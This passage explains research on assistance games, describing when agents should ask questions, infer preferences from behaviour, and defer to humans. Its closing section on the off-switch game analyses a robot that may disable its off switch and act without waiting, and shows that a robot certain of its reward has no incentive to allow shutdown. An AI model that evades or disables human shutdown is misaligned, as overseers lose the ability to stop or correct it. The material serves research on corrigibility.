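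The paper's formula, as printed, finds the best action separately for each reward function and then averages the resulting values. This gives every question a value of zero, because the updated beliefs average out to the original belief. But the paper's description in words fits the usual calculation, where the agent averages first and then picks the best action.

In a user study, 22 people answered questions from a simulated car on a crowded highway. The researchers compared the method with asking at random and with asking whenever the car was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

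| Method | Questions asked | Repeated questions | Gap from preferred speed | "Asked at important points" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.2 | 0.0 | 7.9% | 5.3 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 |

Most of the uncertainty method's questions repeated the one it had just asked. An agent can still be uncertain after getting an answer, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask again. The method of Myers and colleagues also assumes that people answer immediately, which they acknowledge would be difficult in city driving.

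Agents can also learn to ask questions without being given a rule for asking them. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two agents together, a "principal" and an assistant, in a small grid world with two kinds of object. Both agents shared the reward, but only the principal knew which kind to collect. They had no language, so the assistant had to learn by watching the principal.

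When the principal could move without penalty, the pair earned an average of 4.6, compared with 4.0 for the principal alone. When every move by the principal carried a penalty, the pair earned 3.6 and the principal alone earned 1.2. The pair would have earned 4.0 under the penalty if the assistant had known the target from the start. Under the penalty, the principal moved just enough to show the assistant what to collect, and the assistant then did most of the collecting.

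In another experiment each agent could see only the cells next to its own, so the assistant had to be close to the principal to learn from its movements. Woodward and colleagues report that their assistants learned to seek information and to ask explicit questions when that was useful. This fits the assistance game, where the shared reward alone gives the assistant a reason to seek information.

### Language models that calculate the value of asking

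*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) applied the formula to language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then proposes several questions, each with a fixed set of answers, simulates how the user would answer them, and estimates how the answers would change its decision. If no question would improve the decision enough to justify asking it, the agent acts.

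They compared this method with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop asking, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The tasks were guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending flights, and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis earned 10 and a correct animal earned 1, so the same uncertainty could matter more in diagnosis than in the animal game.

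Two games show how the stakes affect when the agent stops asking. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the medical game, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. The confidence rule would have stopped there, with the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was worth 0.70 and continued, and by the thirteenth question its diagnosis had changed to constipation. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca with 55% confidence, while the confidence rule would have continued to the seventeenth question.

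On the combined animal and medical task, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 using the value-of-information method and 11.49 using the best confidence threshold. Allowing 20 questions every time scored 14.40, as one would expect when the penalty is so small. At a penalty of 0.05, the 20-question strategy fell to 6.00, while the value-of-information method scored 9.07.

Dong and colleagues also varied the cost for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared its score with the best result from any of the alternatives, after trying nine settings to find it:

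| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Fixed number of questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | -0.96 |

If its estimates are right, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost can't do worse on average than one that never asks. So unless the result in the last row is due to chance, Gemini's estimates of the gain from asking must have been too high. The method has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to state the reward and the cost of a question in the same units.

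In September, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, which also allows for corrections. It compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and possibly being corrected. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions. A version that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54.

These differences are small, partly because the usable range of scores is narrow. Answering immediately scored between 0.50 and 0.56 across models, and a model given the correct answer to rephrase scored only about 0.62. REVOIR's reduction in questions is clearer. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total to score 0.57, while the information-gain version needed 6.9 to score 0.58.

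In the second test, agents planned meals in a simulated household for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. More answers don't guarantee a better plan, because the model still has to use them well.

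### When the estimates are wrong

The theorem that information never hurts uses the agent's own probabilities. If those are wrong, the agent can waste questions or, more seriously, fail to ask, and nothing in the formula would reveal the mistake. Suppose the kitchen robot is overconfident and gives "wants it gone" a probability of 0.97 when the evidence supports only 0.8. It calculates that acting now is worth 9.7 - 0.6 = 9.1 and that a truthful answer would raise this to 9.7, a gain of only 0.6. It therefore won't ask if asking reduces its reward by 1, even though the gain would be 4 at the correct probability of 0.8.

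Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence predicted accuracy reasonably well in the animal game but less well in medical diagnosis, where mistakes are more serious. They checked only the confidence in the model's top guess, while the formula uses the whole distribution.

Language models also disagree about what is worth finding out. De Lima and Yang asked 11 of them whether particular arguments were worth pursuing for various purposes. Most correlations between pairs of models were 0.2 to 0.6. Some disagreement is expected, because the models had no specific decision to make, and the value of information is undefined without one. An agent with only a vague instruction to learn about someone has the same problem.

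More reasoning does not necessarily fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini without their method at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions and its answers improved little. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to work on its answer to the question it had assumed, rather than to check the assumption.

Both language-model methods also look only one question ahead, which can make an agent stop asking too soon. Suppose the owner is away and the robot can ask two housemates, each of whom is right 65% of the time, independently of the other. One answer alone is worth nothing because it can't change the decision. But if both say that she is keeping the papers, the probability of "keep" rises to about 0.46 and the robot should leave the pile alone. Together the two answers are worth about 0.7, but a robot that looks only one question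 ahead never asks the first housemate, however small the penalty for asking.

This problem doesn't arise for an agent that values information for its own sake. Bıyık and colleagues proved that such an agent can safely stop as soon as no single question is worth asking, because later questions together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that values questions by how much they improve its decisions, as the housemates example shows. Planning several questions ahead would solve the problem, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave this to future work.

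### How often current agents ask

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) measures how computer-use agents deal with simulated users who leave out some of their requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%, even though users left out the most on these tasks.

Many of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. So a model that asked more often would not necessarily learn more about what the user wanted.

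The answers could also mislead the agents. About 9% conflicted with the task, and cases with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every attempt failed. An agent that treats such answers as reliable will overestimate the value of asking.

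How often the agents asked depended heavily on the user's instructions. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 78% of cases when the user had requested a review first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16% when the user had told them to act.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the opposite habit in a small live deployment. Its language-model agents had memory, tools and ways to schedule their own work, but they readily asked their operators for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faulty scheduling tools may explain part of this, though the researchers still saw no unprompted independent work after fixing them. These observations don't give a measured rate, but they show that an agent can ask many questions because it is bad at working alone, rather than because the answers are valuable.

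### The cost to the person

The formula needs a number for how much a question burdens the user, which is hard to know. Dong and colleagues assign the same burden to every question, though they accept that real mental effort is more complicated. A tenth interruption may annoy someone more than the first. REVOIR lets users set a budget for how many words they are willing to read and write, and penalizes the agent for longer messages. Neither study tested its method on real users doing their own work.

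How much a person minds being asked is itself a preference, so the agent may be uncertain about it too. One owner would happily answer ten questions about her papers, while another would rather lose a few than be asked about them. An agent that underestimates this will pester people, and they may start answering carelessly, which makes each answer less useful. Some questions also intrude on privacy. Dong and colleagues point out that a medical agent may need to ask about sensitive symptoms, and argue that users should be able to refuse to answer.

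When one person supervises several agents, answering one agent's question delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives the example of a procurement manager whose agents are each handling a different purchase. Two have stopped to wait for her, but one might be able to find the missing detail in the records of previous orders, which would leave her free to answer the other. The paper therefore treats whether each agent should ask and which question she should answer first as parts of the same problem.

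## What can the agent learn from watching people choose?

The robot can learn from the owner without interrupting her by watching what she does, because an owner who wanted the papers gone would tend to choose differently from one who wanted to keep them. Learning this way is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour.

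Early IRL methods assumed that the person acts perfectly. Under that assumption, many reward functions usually fit the person's behaviour, including one that gives zero for everything, because it makes any behaviour perfect. Most later work uses the noisily rational model, where $\beta$ represents the person's reliability.

Suppose the owner walks past the pile, with the bin in reach, and leaves it where it is. Leaving it was worth 0 to her, and binning it was worth +10 or -20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives

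$$P(\text{leave} \mid \text{gone}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.1 \times 10}} \approx 0.27 \qquad P(\text{leave} \mid \text{keep}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1 \times 20}} \approx 0.88$$

Bayes' rule then raises the probability of "keep" from 0.2 to 0.45, and the robot leaves the pile alone. Other values of $\beta$ lead to other conclusions:

| $\beta$ | Probability of "keep" afterwards | Expected reward for throwing out | What the robot does |
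|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.22 | +3.3 | throws it out |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | -3.5 | leaves it |
| 1 | over 0.999 | -20.0 | leaves it |

The robot saw the same thing each time, so the difference comes entirely from what it assumed about her. It also assumed that she could have binned the papers. If she had been carrying a tray with both hands, she would have walked past them no matter what she wanted, and the robot should learn nothing about her preferences.

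### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example of how much a robot can learn from one human choice. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. Only the human knows $\theta$, and the robot starts by treating every value as equally likely.

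If the robot sees nothing, it can act on the mean, $\theta = 1/2$, as the mean-reward theorem allows. Making 90 of either item is then worth 45 on average, and making 50 of each is worth 50, so the robot makes 50 of each.

Now suppose the human makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its mean for $\theta$ falls to 1/6, and it expects 90 staples to be worth 90 × 5/6 = 75. If it sees two paperclips, it also expects 75, and if it sees one of each, it expects 50. The three cases are equally likely, so before watching, the robot expects 66.7 on average. If it were going to learn $\theta$ exactly, it would expect 67.8. Seeing one choice therefore gives the robot about 94% of the gain it would get from knowing $\theta$ exactly.

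She could do better still with a simpler rule, which is to make two of whichever item she prefers. The robot then learns only whether $\theta$ is above or below 1/2, but its expected reward rises to 67.5. The three-way rule gives the robot more distinct signals but puts the boundaries between them in the wrong places. A human with $\theta = 0.35$ makes one of each, and the robot responds with 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, when 90 staples would have been worth 58.5.

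### Why a watched person should teach

The human would also make two of the preferred item if nobody were watching. Most IRL methods assume this behaviour, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert. But it isn't her best choice when a robot is learning from her.

When $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

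For any $\theta$, making staples gives a total of $2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta) = 92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each gives 1 + 50 = 51. The two are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.45. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, about 0.55. Between those values she should make one of each, whereas an expert would do so only at exactly $\theta = 1/2$. The robot's expected reward is then less than 0.001 below what it would get if it knew $\theta$.

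Their paper uses this example to prove Theorem 3, which states that demonstrating expert behavior is not always a person's best response to a robot that expects it. Similarly, someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the backup supplies are, or what to do if the pot stays on the heating plate too long.

The gain in the office is small because the human has only three options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. A simulated human steers for the first half of the time, and the robot infers the reward and steers for the rest. The expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The teacher picks a path $\tau$ by a compromise:

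$$\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward she collects along the path. The second penalizes a path if its features $\phi(\tau)$, such as time spent near each landmark, differ from $\phi_\theta$, the average features the robot would expect from someone with her true preferences. In the example, the teacher visits both good areas.

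The experiment compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn reward functions. With three features, the robot's regret was 11.3 after watching the expert and 0.2 after watching the teacher. With ten features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. In the ten-feature case, the squared error of the robot's estimate of $\theta$ was only slightly lower after the teacher's path (13.3) than after the expert's (15.3), so the teacher mostly improved the parts of the estimate that affected what the robot did.

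No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret her, whereas real users may have to guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still expect experienced users to teach in this way. Users who do so will break the assumption their robots make about them. This is harmless in the office, where the robot's best reply to each choice is the same whether it treats her as an expert or a teacher, but that won't be true in every setting.

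### Corrections, comparisons and the off switch

Besides demonstrations, a robot can learn from people pushing its arm aside, scolding it, or switching it off in a panic. None of these is obviously a choice between rewards, since a reward function that scores robot movements doesn't score a shove. For each kind of behavior, Jeon and colleagues ask what else the person could have done and which robot movement each option stands for. They call the result a *reward-rational choice* and apply the noisily rational formula to the movements.

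| What the person does | What she could have done | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two movements | Picked the other | The movement she picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Any other movement | The movement she demonstrated |
| Pushes the arm | Any other push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
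| Gives an instruction | Any other instruction | Any movement that fits the instruction |
| Praises or scolds | The other one | For praise, what the robot did; for scolding, what she had expected it to do |

Suppose the owner switches the robot off while it is carrying the papers to the shredder. She faces the same rewards as when she walked past the pile, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the robot should again raise the probability of "keep" from 0.2 to 0.45. When she switches it back on, it shouldn't try again to shred the papers.

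What an agent can learn from a person's choice depends on what else she could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, her answer may show that she dislikes robots on the rug, but not whether she cares about the goal. A demonstration can show whether she does, because she could have gone somewhere else. Similarly, a robot told "Do not go into the water" can obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. A robot that considers what else she could have said will therefore treat standing still as less likely to be what she wants.

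If the observations are independent given the reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. It can also choose which kind of feedback to request. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the most informative while the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later. The robot can also learn from which type of feedback a person chooses to give. An owner hitting the off switch rather than giving the robot a gentle push suggests that it was doing something quite bad.

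The robot can draw the wrong conclusion because it usually can't see the list of alternatives and has to assume one. If the owner switched the robot off because she didn't know she could push its arm, the robot will infer too much from her choice.

### What an unbroken vase says about its owner

The agent can learn from the owner's choices even when the owner is absent, as with the lined-up shoes. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this observation into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, Alice tells her robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the shortest route. Because Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she has probably been avoiding it on purpose.

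Suppose Alice would break the vase on 60% of her crossings if she didn't care about it, and on 5% if she did. If the robot initially thinks both equally likely, seeing her cross once without breaking the vase raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.4), or about 0.70. Ten such crossings raise it above 0.999.

The algorithm does the same for whole histories. It assumes that Alice acted noisily rationally for $T$ steps before the robot arrived, and adds up the probability of every past that could have produced the present state $s_0$:

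$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm then adjusts $\theta$ step by step to make the present state more probable, and adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified, using a weight that the researchers tuned. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains why this infers the right preferences. An intact vase is evidence that someone wants it intact, because keeping it that way takes effort and few reward functions would lead to that. Dust on the vase is hardly evidence of anything, since it gathers under almost any reward function.

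They compared the algorithm with a robot that followed the specified reward literally and with two methods that discourage side effects. One method penalized any change to the room's features, and the other penalized making situations harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred from the room |
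|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train that needs batteries, not mentioned | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the toy train test, the robot penalized for change immediately broke the train to stop it moving. In the apple test, the robot that inferred Alice's preferences saw two apples in a basket and concluded that she wanted more. Both penalties for change treat putting a battery in the train as damage, but the inferring robot did not, because it saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running.

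The robot failed in the last test because Alice would never have walked near that vase, whether or not she cared about it. It did better when it didn't know where she had started. Some of the routes it then considered would have taken her over the vase, so finding the vase intact was evidence that she cared about it.

The robot must also guess how long Alice has been there. If its guess is too high, it still learns what to avoid, because the vase has apparently survived even more crossings. But it learns less about what to do, because it infers that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't want apples very much.

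These were tiny grid worlds, and the robot knew how they worked and which features might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed both requirements by training networks to pick out features and to simulate actions backwards. Its algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single state reached by an expert.

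Better simulation doesn't help the algorithm infer preferences that nobody acted on. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they care about it. The algorithm also tends to favour leaving things as they are. If Alice's room is a mess, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even when she has asked it to. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could point out such conflicts and ask her about them.

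### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

All these methods need a model of the human. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot can't learn this model from behaviour alone, however long it watches. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The robot sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

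Suppose the robot has watched the owner until it can predict her perfectly. Her behaviour still fits every one of these descriptions:

- She has ordinary preferences and pursues them fairly well, with some biases.
- She has exactly the opposite preferences and is exactly as bad at pursuing them.
- She has no preferences, and simply behaves this way.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants at each moment is to do what she is doing.

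Watching her more can't show which of the two descriptions is right, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation. A robot that acts for her needs to know, because if the first is right and the robot follows the second, it will work against everything she wants.

The noisily rational formula has this problem because changing the sign of both $\beta$ and $r$ leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers avoid the problem by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. This assumes that people tend to do what is good for them, which no amount of observed behaviour could confirm.

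Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the agent can't find the right description by choosing the simplest one that fits, as scientists often do with theories. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the owner's policy, by applying $p$ to $R$. A few more lines of code turn that policy into the description "she wants to do exactly this". So the useless descriptions are never much longer than the simplest one that fits. The reversed description is also only slightly longer, because it adds little more than two minus signs.

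A realistic account of her is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength, including, for example, why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic account is longer. The rest of the argument also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

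IRL may still work despite the theorem, since people judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which they call *normative assumptions*, and that a robot needs some too. The practical question is how few it needs.

In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah described an attempt to learn a reward function from behaviour. He and his colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner while learning the reward function alongside it, using simulated behaviour in small grid worlds. Without further assumptions, a robot that optimized the learned reward earned about zero true reward on average, as it would have with a random reward function. They then tried two remedies. The first, which Shah says worked reasonably well, was to start with a nearly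 optimal planner and let it change only as much as the behaviour required. The second was to provide the true rewards for about half the tasks, so that the network could learn the demonstrators' biases there and apply them to the rest.

He has since come to see the noisily rational model as a decent default, because it gives every action some probability and better actions more. But it handles systematic errors badly. Suppose the owner wants the papers gone but keeps putting the job off, walking past them on five evenings. The model treats each evening as a separate choice with its own random slip, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the robot's probability for "keep" climbs from 0.2 to 0.99. The robot has mistaken procrastination for a preference, and more evenings like these will make it more certain.

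### People who don't yet know what they like

The owner might also choose badly because she is still finding out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a standard model of learning by trial and error. There are several options, each with an unknown average reward. In every round the human requests an option, the robot selects that option or a different one, and the human experiences the result. The robot sees her requests but never the rewards.

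If the person already knows what she likes and asks for the best option more often than any other, the robot can select whatever she has asked for most, and its total regret stays finite however long they play.

The same strategy can fail permanently if the owner is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that her usual coffee is decent and tries a new one that she would, on average, like more. The first cup happens to be bad, so she goes back to asking for the usual one. The robot keeps serving it because she keeps asking for it, and she never finds out that she would prefer the new one. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can, with positive probability, settle on the worse option for good. They also prove that a better strategy exists if she most often requests whatever has worked best so far. The robot must make her try every option now and then, less and less often, and otherwise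 follow her most common request.

Researchers trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner choose among four options over 50 rounds. One learner usually picked whatever had worked best and sometimes picked at random. A robot trained for that learner raised her total reward by 2.1, while a robot that assumed she already knew her preferences lowered it by 4.0. Robots that made this mistaken assumption left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than no help at all. For three of the five kinds, the mistake also made the robot's belief about the rewards less accurate after five choices than its prior.

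In a variant where the robot either acts or lets the human act, the trained robots first selected options themselves so that the human could experience them, then let her choose and observed her choices, and finally acted on what they had learned. They skipped the first stage when the human already knew her preferences. A reward-learning agent may therefore have a reason to help a person discover her preferences before it tries to learn them.

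The learner who was easiest to help repeated an option after a success and switched at random after a failure. She never settles on the best option on her own, but each request shows the robot whether her last option succeeded, so the pair can in theory do as well as an ideal learner who sees the rewards. In the experiment their regret was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. As in the paperclip example, informative choices helped the robot more than good ones did.

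It is much less clear how to use these results with real people. Chan and colleagues trained each robot by trial and error with a learner whose rule they had written, and used no human data. A designer would first need a model of how people learn about their own tastes, and a wrong model can do damage. The learner who sometimes picked at random benefited only when the robot had trained on exactly her rule.

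### Inferring biases and preferences together

A designer may know which biases are common without knowing which ones a particular person has. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant for this case. It keeps a joint belief about a person's reward function and biases, and it gives advice of the form "have you considered this?" Its model of the person is that she first picks the best action she can think of, with some noise, and then switches to the suggested action with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to her. Each acceptance or refusal is therefore evidence about both her reward function and her biases.

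In one test, simulated travellers planned a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to add anything more than 500 metres from their current route. A traveller who refused a museum might dislike museums, or the museum might be too far from her route. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred whether each traveller had the bias did significantly better than one that assumed everybody had it and one that assumed nobody did.

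In another test, simulated managers decided how much stock to produce, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand. Managers on their own earned 124 on average. With the assistant's advice they earned 186, close to the 188 earned by a machine that knew the true reward and made every decision. The best method that first watched the managers and then took over earned 166.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because De Peuter and Kaski made normative assumptions. They gave the assistant a short list of possible biases and assumed that people otherwise prefer better options. The simulated people also always fit the human model, so no test covered someone with a bias missing from the list.

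De Peuter and Kaski think more of the assistant's advantage came from leaving the decision with the traveller, who could ignore bad advice, than from understanding people better. In the day-trip test, its estimates of people's reward functions were only slightly more accurate than those of the methods that took over the decision.

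## When will the agent let a human decide or switch it off?

Besides giving a person advice, an agent can let her decide whether it acts at all, by announcing its plan and giving her time to stop it. Alternatively, it can make sure that nobody can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a very simple model of this choice.

### The off-switch game

A robot is considering one action, which is worth $U_a$ to a human. She knows $U_a$, while the robot only has a belief about it. The robot wants to get her as much as possible. It moves first and has three options:

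- It can act at once, for instance after disabling its off switch. She gets $U_a$.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for $U_a$, or switches it off, for 0.
- It can switch itself off, for 0.

| Robot's move | She would switch it off | She would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | $U_a$ |
| Acts | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her choice matters only if the robot waits. In the kitchen, the action is throwing out the pile of papers. Doing so is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and -20 with probability 0.2. Switching the robot off leaves the pile where it is.

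Write $\pi(U_a)$ for the probability that she lets the action go ahead. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a]$ on average. Without her, the robot would choose the better of acting and switching itself off. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\} = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[-U_a(1-\pi(U_a))],\; \mathbb{E}[U_a\,\pi(U_a)]\big\}$$

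The first term in the minimum compares waiting with acting, and the second compares waiting with switching off.

### A human who makes no mistakes

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action go ahead if $U_a$ is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Theorem 1 of the paper states that waiting for her decision is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

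The factor $1-\pi(U_a)$ is 1 when $U_a$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the average harm the human prevents. The factor $\pi(U_a)$ is 1 when $U_a$ is at least 0, so the second term is the average benefit she lets through. Neither term can be negative, so $\Delta \geq 0$. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, both terms are positive, and so is $\Delta$.

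For the pile, $\Delta$ is the smaller of 0.2 × 20 = 4 and 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is worth 8 and acting is worth 4, the same values as when the robot could ask a truthful owner. The theorem is closely related to the result that information never hurts. Even if the robot were 99% sure that she wanted the papers gone, it would still gain 0.2 by waiting.

### An agent that is already certain

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth some number $u$. If $u$ is positive, the first term becomes $-u(1-\pi)$, which is negative unless she is sure to let the action go ahead. If $u$ is negative, the second term becomes $u\pi$, which is negative unless she is sure to stop it. So a certain robot has no objection to waiting only if the human is sure to make the right choice, which is Corollary 1. (The paper prints the two cases of its formula for this result the wrong way round, but the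 result follows from the definition of $\Delta$.)

One robot is told that throwing out the pile is worth +4, while another assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two possible values that average +4. They behave identically when the owner is away. If she is next door and makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, the certain robot acts, because it expects 4 from acting and only 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 from waiting for her. The uncertain robot waits, because it expects 7.4 from doing so.

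A robot that is certain about its reward gains nothing by waiting for a human to decide, however rational the human is. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that such a robot never waits if waiting reduces its reward at all. An uncertain robot still waits for a rational human if it gains more from the human's decision than it loses by waiting.

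Benavoli and colleagues also re-proved the main results for a robot that first learns the person's preferences from her choices. They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy choices and decided whether to defer. A robot that kept only the single best-fitting utility function never deferred, whereas robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. This follows from the theorem, and it matters in practice because ordinary neural networks usually give a single estimate.

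### When her decision carries no information

The owner might instead decide at random, letting the robot go ahead with probability $p$ whatever the pile is worth. Waiting is then worth

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[U_a] + (1-p)\times 0$$

This value lies between 0 and $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$, so it cannot exceed the better of acting and switching off. If the human decides by flipping a coin, waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 4.

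The robot is as uncertain as before and the off switch still works, but her decision no longer depends on what the pile is worth. Uncertainty and a working switch are not enough to make the robot defer; her decision must also carry information about the pile's worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which a robot has good reason to guard against.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For any belief, the incentive can therefore be split in two:

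$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\pi(U_a),\, U_a\big) - \big|\mathbb{E}[U_a]\big|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on $U_a$. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it just as often, but at random. For the pile, the formula gives 4.8 - 4 × 0.2 = 4 if the owner makes no mistakes. If she decides by flipping a coin, the first term is zero.

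### How many mistakes the robot can tolerate

Suppose the owner decides wrongly with probability $e$, whether or not she wants the papers. Waiting for her decision is then worth 8 - 12$e$, the same as following an answer that is wrong equally often, so the robot waits if $e$ is below one third.

The same calculation gives a threshold for other beliefs and stakes:

| Probability she wants it gone | Value if she does | Value if she is keeping it | What the robot does without her | It waits if her error rate is below |
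|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +10 | -20 | throws it out | 33% |
| 0.8 | +100 | -380 | throws it out | 49% |
| 0.57 | +10 | -20 | leaves it | 40% |
| 0.97 | +10 | -20 | throws it out | 6% |
| 1 | +10 | -20 | throws it out | 0% |

The first two rows have the same average value, but the robot accepts more mistakes from the human when the stakes are higher. Its threshold for her error rate never goes above 50%, because at that rate her decision carries no information. The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes confident, so a robot that keeps learning from her approvals may come to accept fewer mistakes.

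Deferring is riskier than asking. If the owner is right 65% of the time, her answers don't help the robot, but they do no harm because it can ignore them. If the robot lets her decide, it has to accept her decision. Deferring is then worth only 3.8, which is 0.2 less than not deferring.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. They treat an error-prone human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, because with only two options, a human who chooses the worse one acts just as a rational human with the opposite preferences would. The problem then becomes an ordinary game between rational players in which the robot doesn't know which utility function the human has.

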